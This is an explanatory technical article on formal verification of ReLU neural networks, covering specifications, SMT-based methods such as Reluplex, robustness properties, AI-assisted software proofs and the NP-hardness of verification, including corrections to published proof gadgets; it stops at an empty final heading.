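# Formal verification of neural networks: why it is hard, the first SMT-based methods, and the limits for learned robot controllers

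## What formal verification proves and what a neural network computes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement on every input it can receive. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces the idea to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short program for computing factorials always stops and gives the right result. Turing proved a lemma about each instruction and combined the lemmas into a proof about the whole program. Engineers now use computer-assisted methods based on his to verify processors, compilers and flight software. Mostly over the past decade, researchers have tried to extend these methods to neural networks. Nobody writes a neural network line by line, because a training procedure sets its numerical parameters from examples. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call the verification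 of neural networks an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, their report on the field's annual contest.

The usual alternative to proof is testing, which means running the system on many inputs and inspecting the results. Each test shows only how the system behaves on the input it uses. If a program has only a few possible inputs, an engineer can try them all, but a network that takes real numbers as input has infinitely many. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) makes this point about the ACAS Xu networks, a prototype for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft. It argues that 1.5 million simulated encounters, the scale of earlier certification work, cannot rule out a fault somewhere in a continuous function.

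### Specifications and counterexamples

A proof needs an exact statement of the requirement, called a specification. Albarghouthi writes a specification as a precondition, which defines the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which the output must then satisfy. For example, suppose a program adds 1 to its input $x$, the precondition is that $x$ is at most 0.1, and the postcondition is that the result is at most 1. The program violates this specification because $x = 0.1$ gives 1.1. An allowed input on which a system violates its specification is a counterexample, and one is enough to refute the claim that the system meets the specification.

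For a network that computes a function $f$, with a set $X$ of allowed inputs and a postcondition $\psi$, the requirement is

$$\forall x \in X:\ \psi(f(x)).$$

No computer can go through infinitely many inputs one at a time, so verification programs turn the statement around. Every $x$ in $X$ has the property exactly when no $x$ in $X$ lacks it. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) sets out, the program therefore works on the opposite question, whether there is a counterexample:

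$$\exists x \in X:\ \neg\psi(f(x)).$$

If the constraints that define a counterexample have no solution, the requirement holds for all of $X$, and the standard output is UNSAT, for "unsatisfiable". The output SAT means that a counterexample exists, so the network violates the requirement. Ladner and colleagues explain that the specification files in the annual competition follow this convention and describe the counterexample rather than the requirement.

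A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "holds" when the network violates the specification. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns "holds" or "violated". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. When a verifier returns "violated", it can supply a counterexample, and anyone can check it by running the network on that input. There is no such quick check for "holds", so the value of that answer depends on the verifier's soundness.

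Many verifiers give up completeness for speed. They compute a region that contains every output the network can produce, and usually some that it cannot. If the whole region meets the postcondition, so does the network. If part of the region fails, that part may contain only outputs the network cannot produce. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining networks' decisions, calls this a "don't know" state, in which the property is true but the verifier cannot prove it.

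### ReLU networks

A neural network computes a list of output numbers from a list of input numbers, in layers. Each node takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. In many networks this function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x).$$

A ReLU passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. It is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Katz and colleagues write the values of layer $i$ as a vector $V_i$, so that the whole computation comes down to one repeated rule,

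$$V_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i V_{i-1} + B_i),$$

where $W_i$ is the matrix of weights, $B_i$ is the vector of biases, and the ReLU acts on each entry separately. The output layer usually has no ReLU, so outputs can be negative. In a classifier each output is the score of one label, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer. Training chooses the numbers in $W_i$ and $B_i$. Verification starts afterwards, when those numbers no longer change.

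A very small network from *Reluplex* will be useful throughout. It has one input $x$ and two hidden nodes. The connection to one hidden node has weight 1, so that node computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$; the connection to the other has weight −1, so that node computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The output adds them:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

For $x = 3$ the sum is 3 + 0, and for $x = -3$ it is 0 + 3. The network computes the absolute value $|x|$. Katz and colleagues write that its output is always identical to its input, but by their own equations this is true only when $x$ is at least 0. The error doesn't affect their worked example, which keeps $x$ between 0 and 1. Under the definitions above, "the output equals the input for every $x$" is a valid specification, and $x = -3$ is a counterexample to it.

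The graph of $|x|$ consists of two straight pieces that meet at a corner, where one ReLU switches off and the other switches on. Larger ReLU networks are also piecewise linear, in more dimensions. When the set of active ReLUs is fixed, the network computes a linear function, which is easy to reason about, but that set changes with the input.

### SAT solvers, linear programming and SMT solvers

A SAT solver takes a logical formula whose variables can only be true or false, and tries to find values that make the formula true or to prove that there are none. The formula "($p$ or $q$) and (not $p$ or $r$)" is satisfiable, for instance with $p$ and $r$ true and $q$ false. The formula "($p$ or $q$) and not $p$ and not $q$" is unsatisfiable. A formula with a few hundred variables has too many combinations of values to try one by one, and no known algorithm is fast on every formula. *The Silent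 (R)evolution of SAT* (Hecher, Fichte and colleagues, 2023) describes how a breakthrough around the year 2000 made solvers orders of magnitude faster and turned them into everyday tools, even though SAT is a textbook example of a theoretically hard problem.

A linear program is a list of linear equations and inequalities over real numbers that must all hold at once, such as $0 \le x \le 1$, $y = x$ and $y \ge 0.5$, usually together with a linear quantity to maximize or minimize. The classic algorithm for solving linear programs is the simplex method. Verification needs only its first phase, which finds a solution, not necessarily the best one, or establishes that none exists. The weighted sums inside a network fit this format exactly. A ReLU does not, because all the constraints in a linear program must hold together, and a ReLU requires a choice between two cases: either the input is positive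 and the output equals it, or the input is not positive and the output is 0.

An SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories") puts the two together. It accepts formulas in which arithmetic statements take the place of the true-or-false variables, for example "($x + y \le 0$ and $x - 2y < 10$) or $x > 100$". In the most common design a SAT engine first ignores the arithmetic and picks a set of inequalities that would make the formula true. It passes them to a second component, called the theory solver, which checks whether any real numbers satisfy them all; for linear arithmetic the simplex method can do this job. If no such numbers exist, the SAT engine excludes that choice and makes another. A ReLU with input $u$ and output $v$ now becomes an ordinary formula:

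$$(u > 0 \Rightarrow v = u) \ \wedge\ (u \le 0 \Rightarrow v = 0).$$

Albarghouthi shows that one such formula per node and one equation per connection describe a ReLU network exactly, and that their total length grows in proportion to the size of the network.

Suppose the specification for the small network is that $y$ never exceeds 1 when $x$ lies between −1 and 1. The solver receives the formula for the network together with $-1 \le x \le 1$ and the negated postcondition $y > 1$. Two ReLUs allow four combinations:

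| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ | What follows | Can $y > 1$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | $x > 0$ and $y = x$ | no, since $x \le 1$ |
| inactive | active | $x < 0$ and $y = -x$ | no, since $x \ge -1$ |
| active | active | $x > 0$ and $x < 0$ | no such $x$ |
| inactive | inactive | $x = 0$ and $y = 0$ | no |

No row has a solution, so the answer is UNSAT. Four small calculations are enough to show that the specification holds for infinitely many inputs. If the last constraint is $y \ge 0.5$ instead, the top row has solutions, and the solver can return SAT with $x = 0.5$.

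### Adversarial examples and local robustness

Much of the demand for such proofs comes from a weakness of image classifiers. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) shows photographs of automobiles that a well-trained network labels correctly, next to slightly altered copies that the same network labels as a bird, a frog, an airplane or a horse. Often the human eye cannot detect the alteration. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example. Resizing a camera image or a change in the light can have the same effect, even without an attacker.

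Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, define the term formally. They start from an input that the network and a human label alike. An adversarial example is a second input, within a set distance of the original, to which the human gives the same label as before and the network gives a different one. No solver can evaluate the human's part in this definition. Verification replaces it with an assumption, that everything close enough to the original deserves the original's label, and what is left is a purely mathematical property. A network is locally robust at an input $x$, for a distance $\delta$, if

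$$\forall x':\quad \|x - x'\|_\infty \le \delta \ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{label}(x') = \mathrm{label}(x).$$

The expression $\|x - x'\|_\infty$ is the maximum norm, the largest difference between $x$ and $x'$ in any single coordinate. For a greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, with 28 by 28 pixels and brightness from 0 to 1, a $\delta$ of 0.1 means that each of the 784 pixels may independently become lighter or darker by up to 0.1. These pictures form a box in 784 dimensions, described by two linear inequalities per pixel, which a solver can handle easily. The negated requirement is that at least one of the nine other digits scores at least as high as the original, which is encoded as nine conditions joined by "or". An UNSAT result proves that the box contains no adversarial example, and a SAT result comes with a picture that is an adversarial example, provided a human would still read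 it as the same digit.

Suppose the small network labels an input "far" when its output is at least 0.5 and "near" otherwise. At $x = 0.8$ it is locally robust for $\delta = 0.2$, because all inputs between 0.6 and 1 get the same label. It is not robust for $\delta = 0.4$, because the counterexample $x' = 0.45$ is within the allowed range and gets the other label. A proof of local robustness covers only one box around one input, and no verifier can determine whether the specification should define closeness by pixel values.

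### Why methods for ordinary programs do not carry over

Formal verification already works on conventional software at industrial scale. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes its use in avionics. The tool Astrée checks C programs of up to a few million lines for run-time errors such as arithmetic overflow and invalid memory access. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a computer-checked proof that the compiled program does what the source code does.

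To prove that a large program does its job, engineers usually split the proof into parts that follow the structure of the code. They give each function a contract, which states what must be true when the function is called and what will be true when it returns, and each loop an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. If a program contains a sorting routine, engineers prove once that it returns its list in order, then use that fact in later proofs without re-examining the routine's code. This works because a programmer wrote the routine for a purpose, and the contract states that purpose mathematically.

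A weight matrix has no parts of this kind. Training adjusts the weights together to reduce the error on a set of examples, and no one assigns a function to any individual node. Nodes therefore have no contracts that could be proved separately and combined into a larger proof. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of technical notes, traces the problem to the design stage, because the design of a learning system determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

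Aviation certification faces the same gap. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) compares neural networks with DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, which asks developers to trace source code back to the requirements it implements. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practically impossible for trained weights. The standard's measures of test coverage also become meaningless, because a network runs the same short routine of multiplications and additions for every input, and its behaviour depends on the weights. They cite a case in which a single random test input exercised 100% of the code. They could fit a network into the existing standard only at Level D, the second-lowest of its five levels of criticality, where the problematic objectives do not apply.

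Part of the older approach still applies to networks. Each node's formula serves the same purpose as Turing's lemma for each instruction, and together the formulas describe the whole network exactly. Networks are also easier to verify in one respect. Rice's theorem rules out a tool that automatically decides correctness for every program, in large part because programs can contain loops of unpredictable length. A ReLU network of the kind described here has no loops, and linear arithmetic is decidable, so a verifier for it can be both sound and complete, at least in exact arithmetic. But a node's formula describes only a sum and a maximum. It doesn't establish a property such as "this list is now in order" that the next step of the proof could use, so the verifier has to work through the arithmetic of the whole network.

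## Why it is hard to state what a learned function should do

A verifier needs a specification, and for many networks nobody can write one, because engineers mostly use training when they cannot write the rule themselves. For example, a network in a car's camera system may have to decide whether an image shows a pedestrian. People can do this at a glance, but no one has a formula over pixel values that is true of images with a pedestrian and false of all others. Requirements for conventional software are often easier to state. Even for a long and intricate sorting routine, the requirement fits on one line.

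Huang and colleagues describe the situation with two functions. The function $f$ gives each image the label that a person would give it. The network computes another function, $\hat f$, which approximates $f$ from a finite set of labelled examples. The natural specification would be

$$\forall x:\ \hat f(x) = f(x),$$

but $f$ has no written definition, and people know its values only for images that somebody has already labelled. Image classifiers therefore have no formal specification in the usual sense, as Huang and colleagues put it. The traditional measure of a classifier is its risk, the probability that it mislabels an image drawn at random from the images it is likely to meet. A network with a very low risk can still be badly wrong about one particular image. Estimating the risk also means labelling a sample by hand and counting the errors, which is testing again.

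Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, place the problem in a wider list. Formal verification needs three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. They identify five challenges for systems that learn:

- modelling the environment
- writing the specification
- modelling a system whose behaviour comes from data
- building computational engines that are fast enough
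- designing systems that are correct by construction

Their example for the second challenge is a module in an autonomous vehicle that tells humans from other objects. They ask what its specification could be, and later suggest that writing one may be impossible when the task involves a version of the Turing test, where human judgement is the standard of success.

Seshia and colleagues advise specifying the behavior of the whole vehicle instead of the learned part. "The vehicle keeps a minimum distance from every object while it moves" is easy to write as mathematics, and it doesn't mention pixels or pedestrians. They believe such system-level requirements are easier to state in many cases, perhaps most. But to prove that the vehicle keeps its distance, someone has to model how a person on the road becomes an image in the camera. This is part of modeling the environment, the first challenge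 on their list. They write that for a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables such a model needs. A model that deliberately allows more than can really happen tends to produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless in practice. Camera-based robot controllers have the same problem.

### Substitute specifications

Most work on verifying networks still verifies the network itself but checks a weaker property that somebody can write down. The most familiar is local robustness. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) uses it to illustrate a single competition problem, which consists of a classifier of handwritten digits, one input image, a distance and a time limit. A benchmark might contain a hundred such images. Proving robustness for all of them rules out adversarial examples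 within the given distance of each, but a new camera image will almost certainly be too far from all of them for the proofs to cover it.

**Rules about physical quantities** are possible when the inputs mean something to an engineer. Each ACAS Xu network takes five numbers, including the distance and direction to the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. An engineer can require that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is near, directly ahead and approaching. This rule covers a whole region of situations rather than only the inputs close to one example, and a pilot can read it and object to it. But engineers can only write rules for situations they think of. Within its region, this rule excludes one bad answer but doesn't determine which of the other four is right. A rule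 can also be too strict, as with one ACAS Xu rule whose violation turned out to be acceptable on inspection.

**Agreement with a reference table** comes closest to a complete specification. Engineers trained the ACAS Xu networks to replace a large table of precomputed scores that needed too much memory for the onboard hardware. The network should therefore always give the same advice as the table, but the table has entries only at selected points, so someone must decide what it implies between them. The borders between one piece of advice and the next will also rarely match exactly, so strict agreement will fail somewhere near almost every border, and someone must choose a tolerance. Even a network proven to agree with the table will repeat any mistakes in it. This method also works only where somebody has already computed the right answers by other means, so it can't be used for the pedestrian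 example.

**Monotonicity** is the requirement that the output never fall when a chosen input rises. Suppose a network estimates a car's stopping distance from its speed and the state of the road. A higher speed should never give a shorter estimate. If $x'$ differs from $x$ only in having a higher speed, the specification is

$$\forall x, x' \in X:\ x_{\text{speed}} \le x'_{\text{speed}} \ \Rightarrow\ f(x) \le f(x').$$

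The small network from the previous section, which computes $|x|$, is monotone for inputs between 0 and 1 but not for inputs between −1 and 1, since its output falls from 1 to 0 as $x$ rises from −1 to 0. Requiring monotonicity lets us use the fact that stopping distance does not fall as speed rises, without knowing the distances. But the requirement is weak because it leaves the distances open, so a network that returns five metres for every speed satisfies it. It is also useful only when we know which way the output should move as an input increases, and we don't know this for pixels, since a brighter pixel makes a pedestrian neither more nor less likely.

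**Global robustness** drops the tie to particular examples. It requires that any two nearby inputs, anywhere in the allowed set, give nearby outputs:

$$\forall x, x' \in X:\ \|x - x'\|_\infty \le \delta \ \Rightarrow\ |f(x) - f(x')| \le \varepsilon.$$

In local robustness, $x$ is a fixed picture and only $x'$ varies. Here both vary, so the verifier has to handle two copies of the network, with the same weights but separate variables, which doubles the number of ReLUs. Monotonicity needs two copies for the same reason. The small network meets this requirement with $\varepsilon = \delta$, because $|x|$ never changes by more than $x$ does.

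Global robustness is hard to define for a classifier's labels. If the small network separates "far" from "near" at an output of 0.5, the inputs 0.5 and 0.499 get different labels, and for any smaller $\delta$ there is a closer pair that does too. Any classifier that uses more than one label has such a border if its inputs form one connected region, so no useful classifier on such a region can keep its label fixed under every small change. A common-sense fix is to require the same label only where the winning score leads by some margin, but this guarantees nothing for inputs near the border, which may be the difficult cases.

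**Perturbations from a generative model** address a different weakness, namely that a change in the light or in the distance of an object alters thousands of pixels together, and by large amounts. A generative network $g$ takes a short list of numbers $z$, which may stand for distance or lighting, and produces an image. The specification then ranges over these numbers instead of pixels:

$$\forall z \in Z:\ \psi(f(g(z))).$$

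Since $g$ is itself a network, a verifier can treat $g$ followed by $f$ as one larger network. Kaulen and colleagues' competition includes such a benchmark, called cGAN. Its generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance from the image, and the specification requires the estimate to be close to the requested distance. A small box in $z$ can cover changes that no small box of pixels would contain. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If it never draws a pedestrian under an umbrella, the guarantee does not cover that case. People must also judge whether a vehicle requested at twenty metres really looks twenty metres away, so part of the missing specification is now in the generator.

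**Boxes in a sentence-embedding space** extend local robustness to language, where the gap between the mathematics and the intended meaning is widest. Text has no pixels to change slightly, so a separate network, the embedding, first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. It is meant to place sentences with similar meanings close together. The safeNLP benchmark in the same competition verifies classifiers that work on these numbers. Part of its data consists of ways people ask a chatbot whether it is a robot, which the system should recognize however the user phrases the question. The specification requires the classifier to give the same label to every point in a given box in the embedding space.

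Every point in a box around a picture is also a picture, but nearly all the points in a box around a sentence's embedding correspond to no sentence. This is because there are finitely many sentences of limited length, while the box contains infinitely many points. A small box may contain only the original sentence, and the proof then establishes no more about real sentences than a single run of the classifier would. A large box may contain sentences with a different meaning, for which the required label is wrong. Verification researchers can shape the box around the embeddings of known rewordings, which ensures that it contains some real text, but a new rewording may still fall outside. The answer "violated" is also less informative, since the counterexample may be a point that no user could produce by typing.

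### Robustness as a requirement

Many published proofs establish local robustness, but a network can be locally robust and still be consistently wrong. For example, a classifier that labels every picture "3" is locally robust at every picture and for every distance.

The task also does not determine which distance to use. If a handwritten digit moves one pixel to the right, no reader will notice. But some pixels along the edges of the strokes go from nearly black to nearly white, so in the maximum norm the moved picture is almost as far from the original as two pictures can be. Meanwhile, a $\delta$ of 0.1 allows visible noise over the entire image. Huang and colleagues let the user choose the region and the permitted changes, such as scratches or a different camera angle. They call a judicious choice of both particularly important but offer no way to derive it from the task.

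A larger distance makes the specification stricter, and past some point only a network that makes errors can satisfy it. With brightness from 0 to 1, a uniformly grey picture at 0.5 is within 0.5 of every possible picture. If a network is robust with $\delta = 0.5$ at a picture of a 3 and at a picture of an 8, it must give the grey picture the same label as both, so it mislabels at least one of them. The same can happen at smaller distances. Whenever two pictures with different true labels are at most $2\delta$ apart, the picture halfway between them lies in both boxes, so no network can be both correct and robust at the two.

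Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied invariance-based adversarial examples. In these, a small alteration changes the true label but not the network's label, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues built such pictures within the distances for which some networks had been proven robust, and asked people to label them. The networks' labels stayed the same, as the proofs guaranteed, but were now wrong. The researchers also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made networks worse on invariance-based ones, because a network trained to ignore every change up to a certain size also ignores changes that alter the true label.

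Verification researchers reply that a partial specification still excludes real faults, and this seems right for modest distances. If people would give every picture in a certain box the same label, then the full requirement $\hat f = f$ implies local robustness on that box, even if nobody can write $f$ down. A counterexample to robustness then proves that the network mislabels either the original or the altered picture. Once a person has confirmed that the network labels the original correctly, a proof of robustness shows that the label is right throughout the box. The classifier that always answers "3" fails this combined check on every other digit. These conclusions depend on the assumption about people's labels, which is plausible for faint noise on a clear digit but false for the pictures that Tramèr and colleagues made.

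Seshia and colleagues think a "likely" specification, inferred from examples of a learned component's behaviour, could be enough for testing it. An approximate requirement is useful for finding suspicious inputs because a person can examine each one and decide whether the network or the requirement is at fault. But when the verifier returns "holds", there is no such input to examine, so a mistake in the requirement can go unnoticed.

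### Software proofs written by AI

In December 2025, Kleppmann's *Prediction* argued that AI would make formal verification of software vastly cheaper, because language models were becoming good at writing proofs. A large example followed in November 2026, when Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* announced that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents, had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging protocol Signal down to machine instructions. The agents wrote the proofs in Lean, a language whose checker tests every step automatically. The announcement gives a total of over three million lines of proof. Tom's Hardware, in *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, gives higher figures: 1.2 million lines for the reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million to show that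 the compiled program carries it out.

Researchers and a mix of models first translated Signal's security goals into formal statements, and human experts reviewed every one, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). The agents then proved the statements. The whole project took four weeks, and the researchers report that most of their effort went into specifications. Tom's Hardware quotes them as saying that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove." People still have to trust the specification and the description of the machine, which together run to some 26,000 lines, according to Libnanews in *Signal*. Chaudhuri wants people to keep working on the specification. He objects to AI writing both the goals and the proofs, because it would then be tested against goals it had set itself, Xataka reports in *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*.

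The written goals also show the limits of the result. According to Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?*, the proofs cover conversations between two people, but not group chats or the use of several devices. They also assume that certain cryptographic functions are secure. As a check, the team put two long-fixed bugs back into the code, and the system proved that each altered version violated the security properties. This test was possible because "secure" already had a definition that the buggy code could fail to meet.

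*Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026), a work on C libraries, divided the labour similarly in verifying an implementation of ML-DSA, a digital signature scheme. A person set the interfaces, the allowed inputs and the outside assumptions, and reviewed the formalization, while AI agents built the proofs. One contract requires that whenever the key-generating function succeeds, it returns exactly the two keys that the mathematical definition of ML-DSA gives for the same seed. The delivered proof files run to 142,152 lines, but a reader can understand that requirement in a minute because the designers of ML-DSA had defined the scheme mathematically before anyone wrote the code.

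Even with such definitions available, the formal statement can be wrong. In *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026), AI agents translated results from research papers into Lean. One draft described a protocol that derived the secret key from Alice's and Bob's combined data, although neither had access to both. Lean checks whether a proof establishes its statement, but it cannot check whether the statement describes a protocol that two people could carry out. Human reviewers caught the error by reading the definitions.

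*FCP* (2026), a paper on verifying code that language models write, measured how much a proof adds to extensive testing. Of 1,535 requirements that had passed bounded testing, 1,517 could be proved for every input, and 7 failed. In a task about gift cards, however, the formal versions of the request shared a misreading, and the models' code satisfied all the misread requirements. The paper concludes that proofs strengthen the match between code and formal requirement (conformance) but do not change the match between formal requirement and what the person wanted (fidelity).

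*Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay by the software company Galois, argues that verification is expensive but not difficult when there is a good specification, and that the systems that lend themselves to specification are a tiny and unrepresentative niche. That niche includes compilers and operating-system kernels, but not image classifiers. An AI agent could write a formal definition of "this image shows a pedestrian" in seconds, and Lean would accept it as long as it was well formed. But a reviewer would have no protocol document or signature standard to compare it with, and could only try the definition on pictures and see whether the answers looked right, which is how people already test the network.

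## Why checking a network is computationally hard

Even with a good specification, a verifier may need an impractical amount of time to check it. The small network that computes $|x|$ has two ReLUs, so checking it meant going through four combinations of active and inactive. Each extra ReLU doubles the number, so a network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ combinations, called activation patterns. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear, so the verifier has one linear program to solve per pattern, with an inequality for each ReLU that keeps its input on the assumed side of 0. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so checking every pattern could mean solving up to $2^{300}$ linear programs, a number with 91 digits.

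A standard SMT solver that treats each ReLU as an "or" between two cases may have to check every combination of cases. Katz and colleagues observed this worst case in practice and concluded that the approach works only for very small networks.

### How bounds on the input reduce the count

Most specifications limit the inputs, and those limits often settle the state of a ReLU in advance. Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both between 0 and 1, and three hidden nodes:

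| Node | Range of the sum inside | State |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 + 2)$ | 1 to 4 | always active |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 3)$ | −3 to −1 | always inactive |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ | −1 to 1 | either |

Only two of the eight patterns remain. A narrower range of inputs usually settles more ReLUs, so local robustness for a small distance tends to be easier to check than a rule about the whole input space. Katz and colleagues describe an earlier method that checked only regions small enough to settle every ReLU. One linear program is then enough to check a region, but the result covers only that region.

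Many of the remaining patterns are impossible for geometric reasons. If a network has one input and one hidden layer, the sum inside each node changes sign at most once as $x$ increases, so $n$ nodes cut the line into at most $n+1$ stretches with one pattern each. With $d$ inputs, the hidden layer cuts the input space into at most

$$\binom{n}{0} + \binom{n}{1} + \dots + \binom{n}{d}$$

regions. For 50 nodes and five inputs this is about 2.4 million, while $2^{50}$ is more than a quadrillion. Later layers can cut each region again. The number of regions can therefore grow exponentially only if the number of inputs or layers grows along with the number of nodes.

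### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

Complexity theory gives a reason to think that no method can avoid exponential growth on every network. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate, evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

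3-SAT is a standard NP-complete problem. The input is a list of clauses such as "$p$ or $q$ or not $r$", each with three literals (variables or negated variables), and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. To prove that verification is NP-hard, it is enough to show how to translate any such list quickly into a network and a specification that has a counterexample exactly when the clauses are satisfiable. Anyone with a fast verifier could then use it to solve 3-SAT quickly.

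Katz and colleagues give a translation of this kind in the appendix to *Reluplex*. Each variable becomes an input of the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and a negated variable $x$ becomes $1 - x$. For a clause with literals $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, a small group of nodes (a "gadget") computes

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)).$$

For the clause "$p$ or $q$ or not $r$", the three literals are $p$, $q$ and $1 - r$:

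| $p$ | $q$ | $r$ | Sum of the literals | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The top row is the only assignment that makes the clause false, and the only one for which $y$ is 0. Without the ReLU, a clause with three true literals would count three times as much as a clause with one. The last node adds up the outputs of all $m$ clauses, so the total is $m$ exactly when every clause is true. The specification is that the output never equals $m$, so a counterexample is a satisfying assignment. The network needs only one ReLU per clause, so writing it down takes little longer than writing down the formula.

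### A gadget that excludes nothing

So far the inputs have been exactly 0 or 1, but a network accepts real numbers, and linear constraints on an input can only confine it to an interval. If every input is 0.5, then every literal is 0.5, every clause sums to 1.5, and every $y$ is 1. The total is then $m$ for any formula, including unsatisfiable ones.

Katz and colleagues tried to force each input close to 0 or 1 with another gadget. For a very small number $\varepsilon$, it computes

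$$z = \max(0,\ \varepsilon - x) + \max(0,\ x - 1 + \varepsilon),$$

and they required $z$ to lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$. They wrote that this holds only if $x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1. But $z$ equals $\varepsilon$ at $x = 0$, falls to 0 at $x = \varepsilon$, stays there until $x = 1 - \varepsilon$, and rises to $\varepsilon$ again at $x = 1$. It never leaves the permitted range for any $x$ between 0 and 1. At $x = 0.5$ it is 0, so the input that causes all the trouble passes. As published, the translation turns every formula into a query with a solution.

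Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, identified the error. The simplest repair keeps the gadget and requires $z = \varepsilon$ exactly, which is still a linear constraint and holds only at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. Sälzer and Lange's own repair amounts to the same thing with $\varepsilon = 1/2$. Their gadget computes

$$\max(0,\ \tfrac12 - x) + \max(0,\ x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12 = |x - \tfrac12| - \tfrac12,$$

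and they require the result to be 0. This is the small absolute-value network again, shifted by one half. Katz and colleagues corrected the gadget in a different way in the extended version of their paper, which appeared in a journal in 2022.

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, restate the repaired proof, but the gadget they print has an extra ReLU around the whole expression. That ReLU turns the value −1/2 at $x = 0.5$ into 0, so 0.5 passes again. This does not affect the theorem, which rests on the 2021 proof.

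### Why the problem is in NP

NP-completeness also requires that whenever the answer is "yes", meaning here that a counterexample exists, there is a certificate that a computer can check quickly. Katz and colleagues proposed the counterexample itself as the certificate, because a computer can check it by running the network on it. Sälzer and Lange objected that this argument is incomplete. A counterexample consists of real numbers, and the published proof did not rule out that every counterexample contains numbers with extremely long, or even infinite, decimal expansions.

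Sälzer and Lange's repair uses the activation pattern, with one bit per ReLU, as the certificate. Given the pattern, the corresponding linear program can be written down and solved in polynomial time. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version of their paper, also supplies the missing bound. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the program, so a short counterexample exists whenever any counterexample does. They say the extended version of *Reluplex* still lacks this step. They accepted that the result was true but doubted that the proofs had established it.

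Using patterns as certificates also shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, verification takes polynomial time, however many weights and linear nodes the network has. With 20 ReLUs, there are about a million linear programs to solve, which is slow but feasible.

### How simple a hard network can be

The networks in the proof look artificial, so one might hope that some natural restriction makes verification easy. Sälzer and Lange tried several and found that most don't help. A single hidden layer and a single output are enough for NP-hardness. For a formula with $k$ variables and $m$ clauses, let $s_j$ be the sum of the literals in clause $j$. Their network computes

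$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{k} |x_i - \tfrac12| \ -\ \sum_{j=1}^{m} \max(0,\ 1 - s_j),$$

with two ReLUs for each absolute value and one for each clause, $2k + m$ in all. When every input is between 0 and 1, the left-hand sum is at most $k/2$, and reaches it only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The right-hand sum subtracts something whenever a clause is false. The output can therefore reach $k/2$ only at a satisfying assignment. The specification is very plain too: each input lies in an interval, and one output must not reach a certain value. Engineers would want to check many requirements of that form.

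Verification remains NP-hard even for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (0, one positive number and one negative number), whichever two non-zero numbers are chosen. It also remains NP-hard if each ReLU receives only one input with a non-zero weight, as long as the network may also contain purely linear nodes. Ordinary trained networks are more complicated than these in every respect, so they don't fall into an easier class.

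### Worst cases and typical cases

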